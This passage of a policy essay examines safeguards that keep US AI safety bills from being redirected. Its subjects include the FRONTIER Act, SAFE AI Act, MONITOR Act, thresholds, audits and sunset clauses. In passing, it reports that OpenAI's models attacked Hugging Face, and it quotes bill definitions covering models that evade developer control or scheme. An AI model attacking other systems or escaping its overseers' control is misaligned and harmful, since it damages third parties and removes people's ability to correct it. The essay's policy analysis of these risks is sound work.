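Concern about extinction might also become associated with one party. The 2023 essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs* presents climate change in the United States as a warning to safety advocates. Much of the public became more sceptical as the evidence grew and scientists increasingly agreed. The essay attributes this to the social rewards for sharing the beliefs of one's group. Once a belief marks someone as a Democrat or a Republican, more evidence may do little to change it.

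The essay argues that advocates lose people by sounding too certain, though it does not recommend silence. Yudkowsky may have good reasons for saying that, under some assumptions, humanity is almost certainly doomed, but a busy listener will decide he is crazy before hearing the assumptions. The essay favors calm conversation that leaves people time to think. It also suggests that AI safety advocates had an advantage over climate advocates, because the public's views on AI were still weak and did not follow party lines.

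British politicians' reactions to AI risk still mostly don't divide by party. García Martínez expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently but found that their personal backgrounds mattered more than their party. The Conservatives created the AI Safety Institute, and Labour kept it. Labour ministers talked more about economic growth than about losing control of AI, but they acknowledged the danger.

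Surveys of American local officials in 2022 and 2023 had more mixed results. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republicans consistently supported regulation less than Democrats, and also supported fewer policies on safety, fairness and unemployment. But the two parties had fairly similar views about what AI would do, and by 2023 a majority of Republicans favoured regulation too.

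These surveys are old, but they suggest that the parties disagree more about what to do than about how serious the danger is. If so, keeping quiet about extinction would not prevent a partisan fight, because advocates would still be asking for regulation. Asking for policies that both parties could support might help more than softening the warning.

Events in 2026 partly support this. Trump and several Republican senators dismissed the warnings, which shows that speaking about extinction gives opponents a claim they can easily mock. Yet Hawley and the Trump supporters who signed the Humans First letter wanted the government to examine powerful models. A milder subject didn't always prevent opposition either. The White House opposed Utah's bill even though it included child safety rules and had a Republican sponsor.

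## Rules and conduct that keep a law to its purpose

Even if advocates describe the danger openly, other people will write, amend and enforce the law. Several safeguards against redirection already appear in AI bills or in advice to AI safety advocates, including revenue thresholds, independent audits and sponsors from both parties. Purpose clauses, sunset dates, germaneness rules and single-subject rules are general legislative tools much older than AI. Any estimate of how well they would work for an AI law is a guess based on how they have worked elsewhere.

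### Defining the danger narrowly

Officials can misuse a power most easily when the law defines the danger loosely. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after the Commerce Department investigates. But the act tells both to consider the country's economic welfare, and in 2025 President Trump used it to put tariffs on kitchen cabinets and upholstered furniture. Three bills on frontier AI would let the same department block models.

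One of them, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of Trahan and Obernolte's much longer Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, has a fairly tight definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten harm on the same scale as in California's SB 53 (more than 50 people or $1 billion), and the model must contribute in one of a few ways:

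- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes lost jobs, biased lending, a chatbot's political opinions and a fall in a company's share price. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill uses a looser one. Its "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control and scheming, but also serious erosion of civil liberties and competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The last two are real problems, but a testing programme could spend most of its time on them.

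A narrow definition can leave out important dangers. A model that harmed 40 people in each of ten separate incidents would not meet FRONTIER's test, and a model that gained influence slowly over several years might not meet it either.

Companies can also use narrow wording to protect themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk, on the same scale as in FRONTIER, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. The draft does not seem to cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might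 make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was.

### Thresholds

Thresholds determine which companies a law covers. The July text of FRONTIER applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on developers that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It places the heaviest duties on those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

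This protects small companies from rules that a large competitor could afford more easily. But most of the duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion of investors' money and sold only $20 million of products would be exempt from them, although its unreleased model could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This is a strange choice, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. Companies just above a threshold would also have a reason to lobby the Under Secretary to raise it, since they could then escape the duties.

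A capability threshold would instead cover any model that passed certain tests, such as breaking into a well-defended network. This measures the danger more directly, but somebody has to run the tests, and the developer may not know whether the law applies until after training. The list of forbidden traits in Sanders and Casar's bill shows how many AI systems a loosely worded capability threshold can cover.

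Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety laws. He accepted that any numerical threshold would go out of date, and his group's model bill included an office to rewrite the thresholds and a way for citizens to ask the agency to act on new threats. These provisions would keep the law current, but they would also give officials more freedom to change whom it covers.

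### Purpose clauses and written reasons

A purpose clause states what a law is for. In Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the testing programme should give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for overseeing AI. But the preceding sentence in the bill lists national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" as concerns. The list is so long that almost anyone could argue that their project served the bill's aims.

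American courts use a purpose clause to interpret unclear wording, but even a precise one cannot override the rest of the law, as the Supreme Court said in *Sturgeon v. Frost* (2019). Drafters who want the purpose to bind officials have to write it into the provision that grants the power, for example by letting the commerce secretary stop a model only after finding in writing that it poses the risk the law defines.

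Courts can check whether an official's stated reason is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said a citizenship question on the census would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court called this reason "contrived" and stopped the plan. But the case took 15 months, and the challengers had obtained revealing internal documents. A company that would lose sales for that long might agree to an official's demands instead of suing.

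### Sunset dates and reviews

A sunset date makes a law, or part of one, expire unless the legislature renews it. This is the most direct answer to the ratchet, the tendency of emergency powers to outlast the emergency. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and more than 30 states soon followed. Several later dropped or suspended their sunset reviews, which took a lot of staff time and seldom led to the closure of an important agency.

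A sunset clause helps only if it covers the provisions that redirect the law from its purpose. Congress set expiry dates for many of the PATRIOT Act's provisions but exempted secret searches, the part that most resembled redirection. Expiry dates can also put useful measures at risk and give lawmakers new opportunities to bargain, which is how an extension of the 2015 law on cyber threats came to be in the Trahan–Obernolte draft.

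In an AI law, it would make sense for preemption to expire while the safety duties continue. The Trahan–Obernolte draft limited preemption to three years. But according to the official summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, it also authorised $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre only from 2027 to 2029. Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorisation ends, but it doesn't have to, and safety duties would have little effect without money to enforce them.

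Regular reviews are a milder alternative. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Under Secretary would review the rules for safety plans every year, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on whether the AI auditors were independent of the industry. It could also report on how officials had used their power to block models, which would make it easier to notice if a secretary blocked only models made by the president's critics.

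### Independent audits

Audits make it harder for a company to use a safety law to certify itself as safe. FRONTIER's July text includes two kinds. Each year, an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety plan. The largest developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan was good enough. The second kind matters more, because a company can follow its plan fully even if the plan is useless.

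The developers would choose and pay the auditors, although the pay could not depend on the results. An experiment in India suggests this safeguard may not be enough. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with regulators in Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

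Another problem with AI audits is that few people can do them and there is no settled method. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that a blueprint relying on private assessors would require somebody to build an auditing industry from scratch. It added that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might test models faster and more independently itself. But government testers answer to the president, who may put beating China first, while private auditors are more exposed to pressure from the companies.

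### Germaneness and single-subject rules

A germaneness rule bars amendments on a different subject from the bill's. The US House of Representatives has had one since 1789. But its Rules Committee can propose waiving the rule for a particular bill, and a simple majority can agree. The rule also doesn't stop a sponsor from introducing a bill that already combines unrelated subjects. The Senate has no general germaneness rule, though senators can offer only germane amendments after voting to end debate. Its separate rule for budget reconciliation bills did not keep Cruz from including a moratorium on state AI laws, because he tied it to broadband money.

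These rules could keep an irrigation project out of an AI safety bill, but they couldn't keep out preemption, because a clause that overrides state AI laws is about AI. They would also allow useful additions. For example, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

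More than 40 state constitutions go further and limit many or all bills to a single subject. Courts differ greatly in how they apply this rule. In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a law that had begun as eight pages on prisoners' debts to the state and grown to more than 200, covering child sex offenders, eavesdropping by employers and a fee on fuel. The state's lawyers had argued that all of it concerned "public safety". In 2024, Nebraska's highest court upheld a law that restricted both abortion and medical care for transgender minors, reasoning that both parts regulated medical care. In 2026, Nebraska's legislators put their chatbot safety act into a bill on farm data.

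Judges' politics can also affect the result. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen found that in states that enforced the single-subject rule aggressively, judges were much more likely to uphold ballot initiatives that suited their own party.

Strict enforcement is also risky for safety advocates, because one careless addition could invalidate good rules on frontier AI. The Illinois court struck down the entire law, not just the unrelated parts.

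A bill on one subject also has less to offer members who want something else. The original Trahan–Obernolte draft contained education and workforce programmes, according to the Cato Institute, and a study of content moderation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that FRONTIER kept only the core provisions on frontier oversight and still attracted four co-sponsors from the two parties. But co-sponsors do not guarantee a vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026.

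### Ready-drafted bills and sponsors from both parties

Advocates can influence a law's purpose by writing the first version. Congressional aides have little time to do this themselves. Green-Lowe estimated that an aide has one hour a year for each proposal, assuming the aide works 3,000 hours a year across six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 competing proposals per topic. That is probably too little time to write a good definition of loss of control.

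The Center for AI Policy drafted a bill and explained it to congressional offices so that it would be ready after a crisis. Green-Lowe also recommended finding out what each legislator already cared about. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has long defended whistleblowers, so an advocate might ask him to protect employees who report dangerous AI. Using a legislator's existing cause this way is not redirection if the protection helps outsiders learn about a dangerous model. Companies can draft bills in advance too, as Anthropic did.

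Green-Lowe advised advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He thought they had been careless to seek an executive order from President Biden that no Republican had publicly supported, because it made Republicans suspicious of AI safety in general. Another participant in the discussion replied that this opposition was real but weak. Green-Lowe largely agreed because he had found in 2025 that Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk.

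When a bill has sponsors from both parties, each can refuse the other's pet projects. A Republican co-sponsor probably would not have accepted the union jobs in Sanders's data centre bill. But each sponsor can also add provisions, and the bipartisan Trahan–Obernolte draft was long. Bipartisan sponsorship also would not keep out an aim that both parties share, such as staying ahead of China.

It can also mean accepting a weaker bill or waiting longer for a strong one. Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act, but in December he was not formally signed on to Trahan's revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place.

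### Withdrawing support and using elections

Advocates can make their support conditional and say publicly when a bill no longer meets their conditions. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 set minimum terms of this kind. A promise to withdraw support is credible only if the advocates would prefer no law to the changed one.

The Trahan–Obernolte draft is encouraging evidence that this can work. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it was harmful on balance because it preempted state laws. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption. Bullock called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI also praised the changes.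 Industry and labour groups had complained about the draft too, so safety advocates cannot claim all the credit.

Public criticism also had some effect on Anthropic. After advocates attacked its draft bill, the company said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Withdrawing support can fail, though, and a group that does it can lose allies. In 2007 hundreds of groups opposed a federal bill to ban workplace discrimination against gay people after its sponsors dropped protections for transgender people. The House passed it anyway, 235 to 184, and it died in the Senate. The largest gay rights organisation's support for the narrower bill divided the movement for years.

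Elections give advocates a stronger threat. Since 1986 Americans for Tax Reform has asked candidates to sign a pledge against raising income taxes, and most Republicans in Congress have signed it. The pledge works partly because anyone can see when a member breaks it. On AI, candidates might pledge never to vote for preemption without mandatory independent testing. That would be more useful than a promise to support "AI safety", which a vote for age checks could satisfy.

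Such a pledge would also make compromise harder, and campaigns are expensive. Groups that favour AI regulation did well in 2026, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect spending on AI in the 2028 elections to far exceed what both sides spent on the midterms. An advocacy group that needs that much money may start choosing its demands to please its donors.

### The three federal proposals

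All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None overrides stronger state laws, so companies could not use them to get preemption. The power to block models is the part officials could most easily use for other purposes, and the bills grant it in different ways.

The July text of FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would have to describe what created the risk and state the conditions for lifting it, and it would expire unless the secretary renewed it. These are good safeguards, but they have gaps. The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for one. The secretary could also overrule the Under Secretary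 for AI Security. An order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", which the secretary might use to keep a model from a terrorist group without taking it away from everyone else, but might also use to keep it from a company the president disliked.

The bill's standard for acceptable risk is looser than its definition of catastrophe. Auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Someone who badly wanted to beat China could count a military lead as a benefit and approve a very dangerous model. The definition of catastrophe also excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the bill would not restrain a government that joined the race.

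The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Without them, officials have fewer ways to misuse the law but also fewer ways to protect people.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff wrote that he had been hearing for years about an existential threat from AI, and he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff, 2026). His bill plausibly grew out of those warnings.

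A licence is easier to misuse than an emergency order, because officials can block a model by doing nothing, which leaves no finding for a court to review. A company waiting for approval might agree to an unrelated request, such as selling to the Pentagon at a low price. A deadline for each decision, with written reasons for a refusal, would reduce this problem. But if the model counted as approved when the deadline passed, an understaffed agency might approve a dangerous one before finishing its review.

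The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, relates most closely to the danger Coxon described. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. A commerce secretary could not easily redirect this liability rule, because courts would apply it.

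The sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline in November and asked for comments before finishing the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

Limits on growth could still favour particular companies. A rule that let every developer improve by the same percentage each year would keep the leader in front. A regulator friendly to one company could set the limit just above what that company already planned to do. Evaluators inside the companies would also learn which models were most useful for war.

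The SAFE AI Act's timing creates another risk. The secretary would almost immediately gain the power to halt models, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the bill's strongest power would lack most of the standards and evaluations meant to guide it. Delaying the emergency power would be worse if the danger is close, so the better remedy is to require written findings and court review from the first day.

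### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's law gives officials much less to misuse. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the transparency laws of California and New York. Its main addition, an annual audit, begins in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. The audit produces information about a developer's safety practices, which is of little use to a politician who wants to fund a college or punish a company.

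An audit requirement cannot stop a dangerous model by itself, because somebody has to read the audit and have the power to act on it. If the requirement is redirected, companies are the more likely beneficiaries, since a developer could advertise a favourable audit as proof that its models were safe, or use it to argue that Congress need not do more.

### Matching safeguards to redirection

Most of these tools are meant to keep lawmakers from attaching other aims to a safety law, or companies from using it for their own gain. They do little to stop a government that responds to warnings about advanced AI by racing to build it, unless the law also covers the models that the government builds or uses.

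| Safeguard | Origin | Redirection it could stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition of the danger | AI bills | Attached aims, coalition change | Misses slow or scattered harms |
| Revenue and computing thresholds | AI bills | Company gain at the expense of startups | Miss small or efficient developers |
| Purpose clause | General tool | Attached aims, but weakly | Offers little protection on its own |
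| Written reasons for blocking a model | General tool, used in FRONTIER | Attached aims, company gain | Slower action in an emergency |
| Sunset on preemption | General tool, used in the Trahan–Obernolte draft | Company gain | Another fight at renewal |
| Independent audits | AI bills and Illinois law | Company gain | Few qualified auditors |
| Germaneness rule | General tool | Attached aims on other subjects | Fewer votes to trade |
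| Single-subject rule | General tool | Attached aims on other subjects | A court may strike down the whole law |
| Ready-drafted bill | Advice to AI advocates | Attached aims, coalition change | Work that may never be used |
| Sponsors from both parties | Advice to AI advocates | One party's attached aims | Slower passage or a weaker text |
| Public withdrawal of support | General tool, used on AI bills | Company gain, coalition change | Lost allies, perhaps no law |
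| Electoral pressure | General tool, used in 2026 | Company gain, coalition change | Money and rigid demands |
| Rules that also cover government models | General tool | A race | Opposition from the military |
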